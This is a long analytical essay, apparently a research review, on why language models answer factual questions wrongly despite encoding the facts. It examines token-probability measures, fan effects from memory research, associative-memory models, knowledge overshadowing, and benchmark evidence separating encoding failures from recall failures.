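| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The threshold is arbitrary. The share ranges from about 27% to 54% at a threshold of 0.1 and from about 7% to 37% at 0.4, but it is higher in larger models at every threshold. The number of such errors also grows, from 401 in the smallest Llama model to 780 in the largest. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models encode more facts and also more often give wrong answers about the facts they encode.

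### Whose probability is it?

The last column of the table is the main reason to doubt that conclusion. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's wrong answer starts with one of the correct answer's tokens. For example, the model writes "Adam Levine" when the correct answer is "Adam Smith". If "Adam" has a probability of 0.9 and "Smith" follows it 2% of the time, the probability of "Adam Smith" is 0.018. But the formula assigns "Adam Smith" a mass of 0.9, nearly all of which belongs to "Adam Levine". Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate the correct answer from the wrong one in these cases.

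Some of the supposed errors may also be correct answers. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77–83% of the replies that start with a correct token also match an accepted name at the second token. The paper explains these with cases such as a model answering "George Washington Carver" when the correct answer is "George Washington". But the researchers mark a reply as correct if it contains an accepted name, so "George Washington Carver" should pass. A reply that is too short would fail, such as "Saint Lawrence" when the list has only "Saint Lawrence River". Such replies would almost always have a high mass, because the model is writing the right name.

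Marking seems to make a large difference. Llama-3.1-70B gets 44.7% of the questions right in Yeom and colleagues' study. Sok and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, had another language model mark the answers, and report 90.9% on TriviaQA and 54.0% on NQ-Open. Prompts may account for some of that gap. But when Sok and colleagues marked their own stored answers by exact match, the model's average over three question sets fell from 66% to 49%, so the judge model had accepted about a third of the answers that exact match counted as wrong. The problem should be smaller for Yeom and colleagues, who looked for an accepted name anywhere in the reply, which is more lenient than exact match. It would still be worse for larger models, because they are right more often and so have more correct answers that could be marked wrong. Marking could therefore explain some of the rise with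 size.

The clearer cases, which make up 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors, are those in which the model's first token doesn't fit any wording of the correct answer, as with "Mos". Some of the probability on the correct answer's first token may still belong to another answer, since "Saint" begins many names. Some of the cases that share a first token may also be real near misses, in which "Smith" was only slightly less probable than "Levine". Multiplying the token probabilities through to the end of each accepted name would settle both questions. Until someone does that, the clearer cases are the better guide to how often a model gives the correct answer substantial probability but starts a different one.

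The evidence also covers only short replies, because the paper gives conflicting figures for answers in full sentences. When the model is wrong, the average probability mass on the correct answer is 0.77 in the main text but close to zero in an appendix.

### Split wording or a sharper rival

Within the clean cases, Yeom and colleagues distinguish two ways to fail. In one, the correct answer's probability is split among several wordings, as with Saint Basil's. In the other, one wording has nearly all of that probability, but a single wrong token has more. They tell the two apart by dividing the probability of the best correct token, and then that of the winning wrong token, by the correct answer's total probability. For Saint Basil's, these ratios are 0.49 and 0.62. Adding up the correct wordings would beat the winning token only when the second ratio is below 1.

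Saint Basil's is an unusual case. The median of the second ratio is 1.13 in Llama-3.2-1B, 1.45 in Llama-3.1-70B and 1.65 in Qwen2.5-72B, so in a typical clean failure the wrong token has more probability than all the correct wordings combined. In the two larger models, the best correct token holds at least 99% of the correct probability, so the other correct wordings add almost nothing.

To test this, the researchers grouped the 50 most probable tokens by meaning and chose the group with the highest total probability. This corrected 2.4% of the clean cases in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B and 1.8% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B. In the base versions, which haven't had instruction tuning, it corrected 5.7% and 6.7%. Split wording therefore accounts for few errors in any of these models.

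In Qwen3.5-9B, the best correct token averages 0.26 in the clean failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. Total support for the right answer averages about 0.26 and 0.79, according to an appendix, so nearly all of the gap comes from the amount of support rather than how it is split. The paper's abstract instead says that failures and correct answers with the same support differ in how concentrated it is, but the two groups match only in having total support above 0.2.

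The correct answer can have a lower probability either because its own logit is lower or because a competing answer's logit is higher. Neither the probability nor the selection margin shows which is the case.

### What instruction tuning changes

In the clean cases, the wrong token's average probability is higher in larger instruction-tuned models. It rises from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In the base versions it stays near 0.3, going from 0.27 to 0.31 in Qwen and from 0.26 to 0.33 in Llama. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the increase.

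The comparison is more reliable for Llama than for Qwen. The small Qwen base models mostly begin their reply with a line break, in two cases with a probability above 0.9, so their first token carries little information about the answer. The Qwen series also switches from version 3.5 to version 2.5 at the largest size. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides some independent support. It finds that base models' probabilities for the meaning of an answer match how often they are right, and that later training can break this match.

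However, instruction tuning doesn't seem to be why commitment failures are common. At the 0.2 threshold, they make up 42% of errors in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 41% in the tuned version. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures are 40% and 47%. The base Llama model has more clean cases than the tuned one, 210 compared with 170.

Much of this looks like the effect of a lower temperature, which makes the top answer more probable without changing the order of the candidates. If instruction tuning only sharpened the distribution, greedy decoding would give the same wrong answers as before, and the model would assign them higher probability. Repeated sampling would produce the correct answer less often, so the model could appear to know less even though no rank had changed. Tuning can also reorder the candidates, and these averages don't show how often it does.

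### Near misses and the deep tail

Most errors leave the correct answer much further behind than Canberra or Saint Basil's. Sok and colleagues looked up the rank of the correct answer's first token in 16 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They then wrote that token at the start of the reply and let the model continue, to see whether it would finish correctly. These are averages over the 16 models:

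| Rank of the correct first token | Corrected when given that token | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6 to 50 | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Beyond 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.6% |

For the errors in the first row, the model started the answer correctly but went wrong later. In about two errors in nine, the correct token ranks second to fifth. In 41% of errors, it ranks below fiftieth. The count uses only the main wording of each answer, so for some questions another correct token will rank higher.

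The correction rates reflect both knowledge and hints. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without knowing it. To separate the two, Sok and colleagues took questions whose correct first token was outside the top 95% of the probability and paired them by type of answer. They ran each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's, and compared only pairs of tokens that had been about equally probable. In four models, the continuation was more certain after the correct token for 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. This modest difference means that some answers far down the list are encoded. However, Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in another paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that most answers were still wrong after the first token was recovered.

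Another way to identify near misses is to offer the model a list of options. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) counts a wrong answer as a near miss if the model picks the right option in at least three of four orderings of the list. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 52–60% of errors met this test, compared with 6% in Llama-3.2-1B. A model that guessed at random for each ordering would pass about 5% of the time, so the small model's near misses could all be luck. A model that guessed once and kept that answer in every ordering would pass 25% of the time. The larger models do much better than that, although some of their successes probably come from ruling out implausible options.

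The correct answer's output rank predicts fairly well which errors are near misses. When Rana compared a random near miss with a random other error, the correct answer ranked higher in the near miss 77–82% of the time. The model's confidence in its reply identified the near miss only 49–66% of the time, so a confident error can be a near miss or a complete gap in the model's knowledge.

Near misses and answers deep in the tail call for different treatment, though no sharp line separates them. When the correct answer has a probability of 10%, 30 samples will almost certainly include it, and the remaining problem is to choose it. If its first token ranks 1,000th, that token has a probability of at most 0.1%, and even 3,000 samples may not include the answer. Eliciting it then requires a different prompt, a hint or further training, such as reinforcement learning.

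The interference explanation also fits near misses more easily than low ranks. Removing the top token would move a second-ranked correct token into first place, but would move one ranked 800th only to 799th. A competing association could still cause such a low rank, but only if it kept the correct token's own logit low earlier in the computation, and the output distribution can't show whether that happened.

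## What interference between facts is

If interference causes a model to answer Sydney when asked for Australia's capital, then the model would have answered Canberra, or done so more often, if its link between Australia and Sydney had been weaker. Interference can affect only facts the model has encoded, so it can't explain the error of a model that never learned Australia's capital, however strongly that model favours Sydney.

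Testing for interference requires weakening the association between Australia and Sydney, not just banning the word "Sydney". If a program stops the model from writing "Sydney", the model will answer "Canberra" whenever that was its second choice, even if it ranked second by a lucky guess. The ban therefore doesn't show why the model failed. Weakening the association means changing what the model learned or disabling the parts of the network that carry the association. The ideal test would train a second model on the same text with most of the passages linking Australia and Sydney removed, then ask both models for the capital. That is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers use small artificial datasets or intervene inside a trained network.

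A failure can involve both interference and weak support, since raising Canberra's logit would fix the answer just as well as lowering Sydney's. The natural way to decide which explains the failure is to compare Canberra's answer support with that of the capitals the model names correctly. If Canberra's support is as strong as theirs, Sydney is an unusually strong rival. If it is much weaker, even a rival of ordinary strength would have beaten it.

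### The idea in human memory research

Psychologists distinguished what people remember from what they can produce long before anyone asked the question about language models. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had people study lists of 12, 24 or 48 words that belonged to named categories. People who got the category names as cues recalled more words than people who didn't, so the uncued group must have remembered words that they couldn't produce without help. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible. Koriat (2000) describes a later experiment in which people studied one list and tried to recall it three times in a row, and only about half of the words came up all three times. The errors that Kim and colleagues could remove by rewording a question closely resemble these failures of recall.

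Cues helped less when each category held more words. Psychologists call this cue overload. The more memories a cue points to, the less it helps people find any one of them. In 1974, John Anderson studied a related phenomenon, the fan effect. A cue's fan is the number of facts attached to it. People learned sentences that put a person in a place, such as a doctor in a park, and then had to say whether they had seen a given pair. They took longer when the doctor also appeared in several other places.

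Anderson's theory of memory, ACT-R, expresses the effect in a formula. The activation of a memory *i*, which governs how easily a person can retrieve it, is

*A_i* = *B_i* + Σ *W_j* (*S* − ln fan_*j*), summed over the cues *j*

*B_i* is the memory's base level, *W_j* is the share of attention that cue *j* receives, and *S* is the greatest strength a link can have. Suppose "doctor" and "park" each get half of the attention. If the number of places linked to the doctor rises from one to 20, the activation of the memory that the doctor is in the park falls by 0.5 × ln 20, or about 1.5.

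In this theory, the other places weaken the doctor's link to the park. *The Interference Gap* (2026) applies the rule to people and to document-retrieval systems, and in its account, too, the average signal from the right memory falls with the logarithm of the fan. So a competing fact can cause a failure that looks, at the moment of answering, exactly like weak support for the right answer. To rule out interference, one also has to know how strong the support would have been without the competing fact.

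Much of the human evidence concerns speed. In a 2012 experiment, a higher fan made accuracy rise more slowly but didn't lower its final level, although data from 1977 do show a lower final level. A language model uses a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't make up for a weak link by taking longer unless it writes out some reasoning first.

Blocking is the closest human parallel to the Sydney error. Koriat (1995) describes people who cannot recall someone's name but remain convinced that they know it. Sometimes a wrong name keeps coming to mind and seems to be in the way. But the wrong name might come up only because the right one is hard to recall.

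### Fan effects in language models

Two studies have looked for the fan effect in language models, and both put the facts in the prompt. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave two models, Mistral and SOLAR, lists of 26 facts such as "The Nurse is in the Studio". They asked whether a given person was in a given place and recorded the probabilities of "present" and "absent". For pairs that weren't on the list, both models gave the correct answer "absent" a lower probability when the person appeared in more of the listed facts. For pairs that were on the list, the fan made no significant difference.

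They also tested whether typical members of a category, such as robins among birds, are harder to judge than unusual ones. Only two of the six models showed this clearly, and again only for items missing from the list. Even this result appeared only after the researchers discarded low-probability answers, using cut-offs based on the results themselves. They concede that the effects may be too weak to cause recall failures.

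Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, went further with GPT-4.1. They invented names for objects and locations, listed 980 pairs in which each name had between 1 and 20 partners, and asked about every pair along with 980 false recombinations. This table pools five such runs:

| | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
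| False recombinations accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Average log-odds of "yes", listed pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average log-odds of "yes", recombinations | −4.7 | about 0 |

A higher fan made false combinations of familiar names look more like facts, but the model didn't lose any of the listed facts. The gap between the average true pair and the average false one shrank from 11.3 to 8.3, which is still wide enough that a model choosing between them would usually choose correctly. In the ACT-R formula, by contrast, a higher fan weakens the true pair itself.

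Neither result carries over directly to facts stored in the weights, because a model can use attention to look back at a list in its prompt. A test of stored facts would have to vary how many associations a subject acquires during training while keeping constant how often the tested fact appears.

### What else can look like interference

Softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. Raising Sydney's logit from 5 to 6, for example, cuts Canberra's probability from 0.24 to 0.11, even though Canberra's logit is still 4 and its lead over Melbourne is unchanged. A drop in the correct answer's probability therefore doesn't show that the competing answer impaired recall.

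Some tokens also score highly whatever the question is, because they are common in text. To check for this, a researcher can ask for the capital of an invented country. If Sydney's score is 2 higher than Canberra's for the invented country but only 1 higher for Australia, naming Australia helps Canberra more than Sydney. In that case, the model's general preference for the word "Sydney" explains the error better than anything it has learned about Australia.

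A model's training text may also include the false claim that Sydney is the capital, which many people believe. Weakening that association would help too, so the counterfactual alone doesn't distinguish this case from a mix-up between true facts. In a mix-up, the model learned that Sydney is Australia's largest city and retrieved it in answer to the wrong question, so better retrieval could help. But if the model learned that Sydney is the capital, retrieval worked and the error came from the training text. Experiments that train only on true statements rule out false training text as the cause.

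Competing answers can also come from the prompt. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models, including GPT-5, a stream of changing values, such as "impressionism" and later "baroque" for visual art. After 300 values per category, the models could name the first value about 25% of the time and the latest only 3% of the time. Over half of the errors about the latest value were earlier values from the same category. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that "doctor" meant "forest" and measured how strongly "hospital" still competed. The familiar word generally interfered more when the model ordinarily preferred it more strongly, except when the new meaning was the word's opposite. In five small models, some interventions lowered the familiar word's logit but did not restore the margin between it and the new meaning, because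 they lowered the new meaning's logit too. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" against what 31 models had memorised, and found that rewording the question could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. They also asked the questions without the false statements, and found that several small models that never gave the memorised author of a book did not know the author to begin with. Other studies of competition could use the same check. Users can remove interference from the prompt by editing it, but stored facts still compete when the prompt is clean.

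### Why one rival can't explain a low rank by itself

Deleting the top-ranked token lets the model give a correct answer that ranked second, but an answer that ranked 40th would need 39 deletions. In 41% of the errors that Sok and colleagues examined, the correct first token ranked below 50th, so competition between two tokens at the output leaves a large share of model errors unexplained.

However, an association acts before the output, and a single one can affect every logit by changing the final vector. The association with Sydney could push that vector away from Canberra's direction, which would lower Canberra's logit. If the rows for Australian cities in the unembedding matrix point in similar directions, a push towards Sydney could also raise the logits for Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth. Interference could also occur earlier, when attention extracts information about the subject. If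 it extracts the largest city instead of the capital, little of the information about Canberra reaches the last position, and Canberra could end up at almost any rank.

When the correct answer ranks far below many other candidates, interference can explain the error only if weakening the rival association raises the correct answer's own support or lowers many of those candidates together, since lowering one rival token would leave the others ahead.

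### A memory small enough to calculate by hand

A linear associative memory makes these possibilities concrete. It stores links between cues and answers in one matrix, with each cue and each answer represented by a vector of length 1. A link of strength *s* between cue *e* and answer *u* adds *s* times their outer product, so the whole memory is

*W* = Σ *s_i* *u_i* *e_i*ᵀ

To look something up, multiply *W* by a cue. The score of each answer is the dot product of its vector with the result.

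Suppose the memory holds two facts. The cue "capital of Australia" leads to Canberra with strength 10, and the cue "largest city of Australia" leads to Sydney with strength 200. The strengths could stand for how often each fact came up in training. The two cues have something in common, so their dot product is 0.08, while the two answers are orthogonal, with a dot product of 0. Looking up the capital gives

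*W e*_capital = 10 *u*_Canberra + (200 × 0.08) *u*_Sydney = 10 *u*_Canberra + 16 *u*_Sydney

Canberra scores 10 and Sydney scores 16, so the memory gives the wrong capital even though it holds the right one. Without the link to Sydney, Canberra would win by 10 to 0, so this is interference as defined above. The error would also disappear if the rival's strength fell below 125 or the overlap fell below 0.05. The error goes only one way. When the memory is asked for the largest city, Sydney scores 200 and Canberra scores 0.8.

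If the answer vectors are orthogonal, Canberra scores 10 whether or not the memory also stores a link to Sydney. A wrong answer with a stronger link can outscore Canberra but can't lower its score, so Canberra would fall to 40th place only if 39 wrong answers each had a stronger link of their own. Overlap between the answers changes this in two ways. First, the link to Sydney can lower Canberra's score. If the dot product of their vectors is −0.5, Canberra's score drops to 10 − 0.5 × 16 = 2. Second, the link to Sydney can raise the scores of other wrong answers. If Melbourne has no link of its own but its vector has a dot product of 0.7 with Sydney's and 0 with Canberra's, it scores 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, which beats Canberra's 10. The same is true of every other such answer whose dot product with Sydney is above 0.625, so one strong link could put dozens of wrong answers ahead of the right one.

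The example's biggest simplification is that it just adds up mentions. Real training changes the weights to reduce errors, and this error is easy to remove. Adding a link of strength −16 from "capital of Australia" to Sydney lowers Sydney's score on that question to 0 and barely affects the question about the largest city. With only two facts to store, a model can avoid the mistake even though the cues overlap.

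Cues must overlap when there are many facts, because a memory whose vectors have *d* numbers can hold only *d* facts if all cues are orthogonal. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that with random, overlapping cues, such a memory can hold close to *d*² facts, up to logarithmic factors, provided that every cue has its own answer. When several cues share an answer, such as several people born in the same city, the capacity may be as low as *d*.

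*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives the exact limit for a memory that must score every cue's own answer above all others. When *d* is large, the maximum number of facts *p* satisfies *p* log *p* = *d*²/2. For *d* = 1,000, that is about 46,000 facts, compared with 1,000 for orthogonal cues. Up to that limit, some matrix gets every fact right even though the cues overlap, so interference below it must come from training that fails to find such a matrix. One example is a memory that adds up its links. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) cites an earlier guarantee for this kind of memory, which requires a considerably larger memory for the same number of facts.

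These proofs are about random associations, and the construction in the 2024 paper gives every fact the same strength. They don't cover cases where one fact gets 20 times as much training as another. A transformer also combines the subject and the relation over many layers, and Hochman and colleagues found that most facts have a second route. The transformer also rescales its final vector. If it rescaled the vector in the example to length 10, Canberra's logit would be 5.3 with the Sydney link and 10 without it. The rival would then lower Canberra's logit after all, though rescaling alone can't change the order of the candidates.

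### Knowledge overshadowing

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers tested competition between facts by controlling what the models learned: *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers call the effect knowledge overshadowing.

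In each experiment, the researchers build groups of training examples that share most of their text. In a task about locations, the shared text is a question about where an event happened. For instance, five event descriptions have the answer Dubai, while a sixth has the answer Istanbul. The facts are invented, so the models can't know them from earlier training. After training, the researchers ask about the sixth event and check whether the model answers Dubai.

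Their measure is the rate at which the model gives the popular answer to the rare question, divided by the rate at which it gives that answer to the popular questions, where it is correct. Errors of any other kind don't count. These are some of the 2024 results, by how many popular examples there were for each rare one:

| Model and task | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
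| Llama-2-7B, locations | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-J-6B, locations | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Pythia-2.8B, random tokens | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Pythia-160M, random tokens | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

The popular answer intrudes more often as it becomes more dominant, in every row. It also intrudes more often when the shared text is long compared with the words that tell the questions apart. The 2025 paper measures this with a ratio *L*, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the researchers count "singer" as one token and the rest as six, which makes *L* equal to 7. (The model answered Kim Jong Un.)

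An associative memory would be expected to show the length effect, because prompts that share more text are cues with more overlap. If a cue were just a count of its words, two seven-word prompts that differ in one word would have an overlap of 6/7, and a purely additive memory would fail as soon as the rival was 1.17 times as strong. Trained models do better. At a ratio of 10 to 1, Pythia-160M still gave the popular answer less than half as often to the rare questions as to the popular ones.

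### The fitted law

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues summarised their results in three formulas, one each for the popularity ratio *P*, the length ratio *L* and the model size *S*:

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P_c*), *R*(*L*) = β log(*L*/*L_c*), *R*(*S*) = γ log(*S*/*S_c*)

*R* is the relative error rate, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, each doubling adds the same number of percentage points. The location results for Llama-2-7B in the table fit this well, with about seven points per doubling. GPT-J fits it less well, since going from 25 to 50 adds 12 points and going from 50 to 100 adds 24. The formula can hold only over a limited range because it eventually predicts error rates above 100%. Llama-2-7B has already reached 100% on random tokens.

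The evidence on model size is the weakest of the three. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, the average rate was 77–79% for the four smaller Pythia models and 82% for the largest. Llama-2-7B averaged 90%, but it differs from the Pythia models in more than size.

The 2025 paper describes the models behind the law as trained from scratch on artificial data, which would be a clean test because the models would have learned nothing else. However, its appendix gives settings only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and mentions fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the artificial dataset. The 2024 paper states that its group lacked the computing power to train a large model of its own. The results may therefore all come from models already trained on a great deal of other text. This is less of a problem for random tokens than for real sentences, but the law may describe fine-tuning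 and not the original training in which a model learns its facts.

The researchers tested the law by using it to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions had an average relative error of 8%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. Although these are real models, the researchers still deliberately caused the mistakes. The datasets are also small, with only ten rare facts at each popularity ratio in each ordinary-language task.

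Both papers give examples of mistakes that arise naturally. OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, named several soccer players when asked for outstanding male nurses. When asked for female AI scientists, it included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. For the second question, the researchers counted 431 mentions of the dominant condition in the training text and none of the rarer one, so there may have been little knowledge of the rarer one to overshadow. Several other examples are failures to read the question. GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the description was short, but 50% when it was long, overlooking the word "dead" in the prompt. The next section covers how far frequency explains errors about real people and places.

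### Subtracting the dominant answer

Both papers propose a remedy that needs no further training. The 2025 version, called CoDA, masks one word of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If masking a word barely changes the predictions, the model is probably ignoring that word. CoDA then scores each candidate by its log probability under the full prompt minus its log probability under the masked prompt, which favours answers that depend on the neglected word.

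For the question about Australia, the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.67 and Canberra 0.24. If masking "capital" changed these to 0.80 and 0.05, Sydney's probability under the full prompt would be 0.84 times its masked value and Canberra's would be 4.8 times, so Canberra would rank first by this ratio.

| Llama-2-7B test | Greedy decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing, random tokens | 20.8% | 46.8% |
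| Overshadowing, dates of events | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| Proverbs with an unusual ending (MemoTrap) | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Passages with the answer replaced (NQ-Swap) | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| NaturalQuestions | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| TriviaQA | 56.0% | 56.3% |

CoDA's large gains are on tests built around a conflict. In the proverb and passage tests, the right answer is in the prompt, so the model has to read it rather than recall it. On tests that ask for ordinary facts, CoDA gains about two points on NaturalQuestions and almost nothing on TriviaQA. Either few ordinary errors come from the model neglecting a word in the question, or CoDA can't correct most of those that do.

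Part of the reason may be that CoDA considers only candidates with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability, to avoid promoting nonsense. In the Australian example, the cut-off is a probability of 0.0067. A correct answer with a very low probability usually falls below the cut-off, so CoDA mainly helps when the model nearly gave the correct answer.

### Did the models ever learn the rare fact?

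The overshadowing experiments come close to testing the counterfactual that defines interference. In the 2025 fine-tuning sets, each rare fact has one training example, while the number of competing popular examples ranges from 2 to 100. Errors rise as this number grows, and rarity alone can't explain the increase because the rare fact's training stays the same.

The experiments don't establish that the model had encoded the fact it got wrong. The test questions have the same form as the training examples, so the model fails where an encoded fact ought to show up. When Llama-2-7B gives the popular answer to the rare question as reliably as to the popular ones, there is no sign that it holds the rare answer. The popular examples may have kept it from learning that answer. That would be competition during learning, and no change to the prompt or the decoding could recover a fact the model never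 learned.

CoDA's success on random tokens is some evidence that the model encodes the rare facts. A random token is nearly impossible to guess, yet accuracy rises from 20.8% to 46.8%, so the model must have stored some trace of many of the rare answers. It may still not have learned the full facts. Each shared text has only two answers in training, a popular one and a rare one, and a model could learn both without learning which words go with which answer. Removing the popular answer's advantage would then make the model give the rare one fairly often by chance.

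The kind of competing answer also matters. Dubai is the correct answer to questions about many different events, so the model has learned something closer to a default answer for that type of question than a competing fact about the same subject. The 2025 paper attributes the errors to overgeneralisation. Sydney is different because it is linked to Australia in particular. To test the Australian case more closely, researchers could teach a model two true facts about each subject and confirm that it can give the rarer one under some wording. They could then weaken the more common fact and see whether the rarer one comes back without further training.

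## Why facts about rare entities fail

Language models answer questions about famous people and places far better than questions about obscure ones. Interference could explain this, because an obscure subject often resembles a famous one. But obscure subjects also appear in less training text, so a model may have stored the fact too weakly to use, or not at all. The overshadowing experiments could vary the competition while keeping the rare fact's training fixed, but in ordinary text competition and training vary together.

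### Accuracy follows frequency

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents relate to each question. They used software to recognise names in 2.1 terabytes of text. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, because in a check of 300 documents counted this way, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

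The number of relevant training documents predicted accuracy well. On TriviaQA, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with 10,000. People who could read the source text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts weren't simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but barely changed on those that had lost few, because the original model already did badly on them. They extrapolated from BLOOM models of different sizes to estimate that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

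*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a book's author. It measures a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly and GPT-Neo 20B answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, they scored 19% and 16%, hardly more than the 15% scored by a model with 6 billion parameters. The larger models' gains were mostly on popular subjects. Some of the correct answers about rare subjects were probably guesses, since a name can suggest a country, and models often answered "red" when asked for a colour.

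Both papers concluded that the models had not memorised the rare facts. The retraining experiment shows that documents about a fact help a model answer, but it doesn't show how. After training on ten documents, a model might not have stored the fact in its weights, or it might have stored it but be unable to recall it from a short question. Neither study tried other ways of eliciting the facts. In the PopQA study, adding a relevant Wikipedia paragraph to the prompt let a 2.7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on the rarest questions, but that would help whether the model lacked the fact or just couldn't recall it.

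### Encoded but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested the two possibilities separately. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. In one, the model is given the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" and must continue it. In the other, it is given the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. Four more questions test knowledge without the passage. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask who the bassist was, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three others. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions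 of these four.

The model answers each question eight times at temperature 1, and another model marks the answers. The grade for a question *q* is

*g*(*q*) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out partial answers and refusals. A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues run the knowledge questions with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. This gives five profiles:

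| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

They tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. These are the results for eight of the models, as percentages of all facts. The last column divides direct recall by the share encoded:

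| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| Gemma3-12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37% |
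| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall about a quarter to a third of all facts even though they encode them. GPT-5.2 encodes somewhat fewer of them than GPT-5, but recall failures still account for more than 70% of the facts it doesn't know with or without thinking.

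In small models, however, encoding failures are more common than recall failures. Gemma3-1B fails to encode 85% of the facts, and Gemma3-4B has about twice as many encoding failures as recall failures. The older conclusion that models hadn't stored rare facts may therefore have been right about many 2022 models, though nobody has run WikiProfile on them.

Larger Gemma models are much better at recalling the facts they have stored. From 4 to 27 billion parameters, direct recall of encoded facts rises from 24% to 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same series that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them, because recall failures stay near 30% of all facts. But the number of facts that could fail in this way nearly doubles over that range, so a smaller fraction of them fail.

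### Rare pages

To study popularity, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. For Gemini-3-Pro:

| | Popular pages | Rare pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |

By these figures, the model encodes but fails to recall about 35% of the benchmark's rare-page facts, and fails to encode only 5.5%. The other frontier models show the same pattern, but the encoding gap is much larger in Gemma3-4B.

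Encoding failures are 11 times as common on rare pages as on popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), while recall failures are 2.4 times as common (36.7% against 15.4%). So the larger percentage-point gap in recall failures doesn't show that rarity affects recall more than encoding. The encoding gap is small in percentage points partly because nearly every fact passes the encoding test. The factor of 11 is imprecise, because each popularity fifth has only about 430 facts, and 0.5% of that is about two.

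### Reverse questions, rewording and thinking

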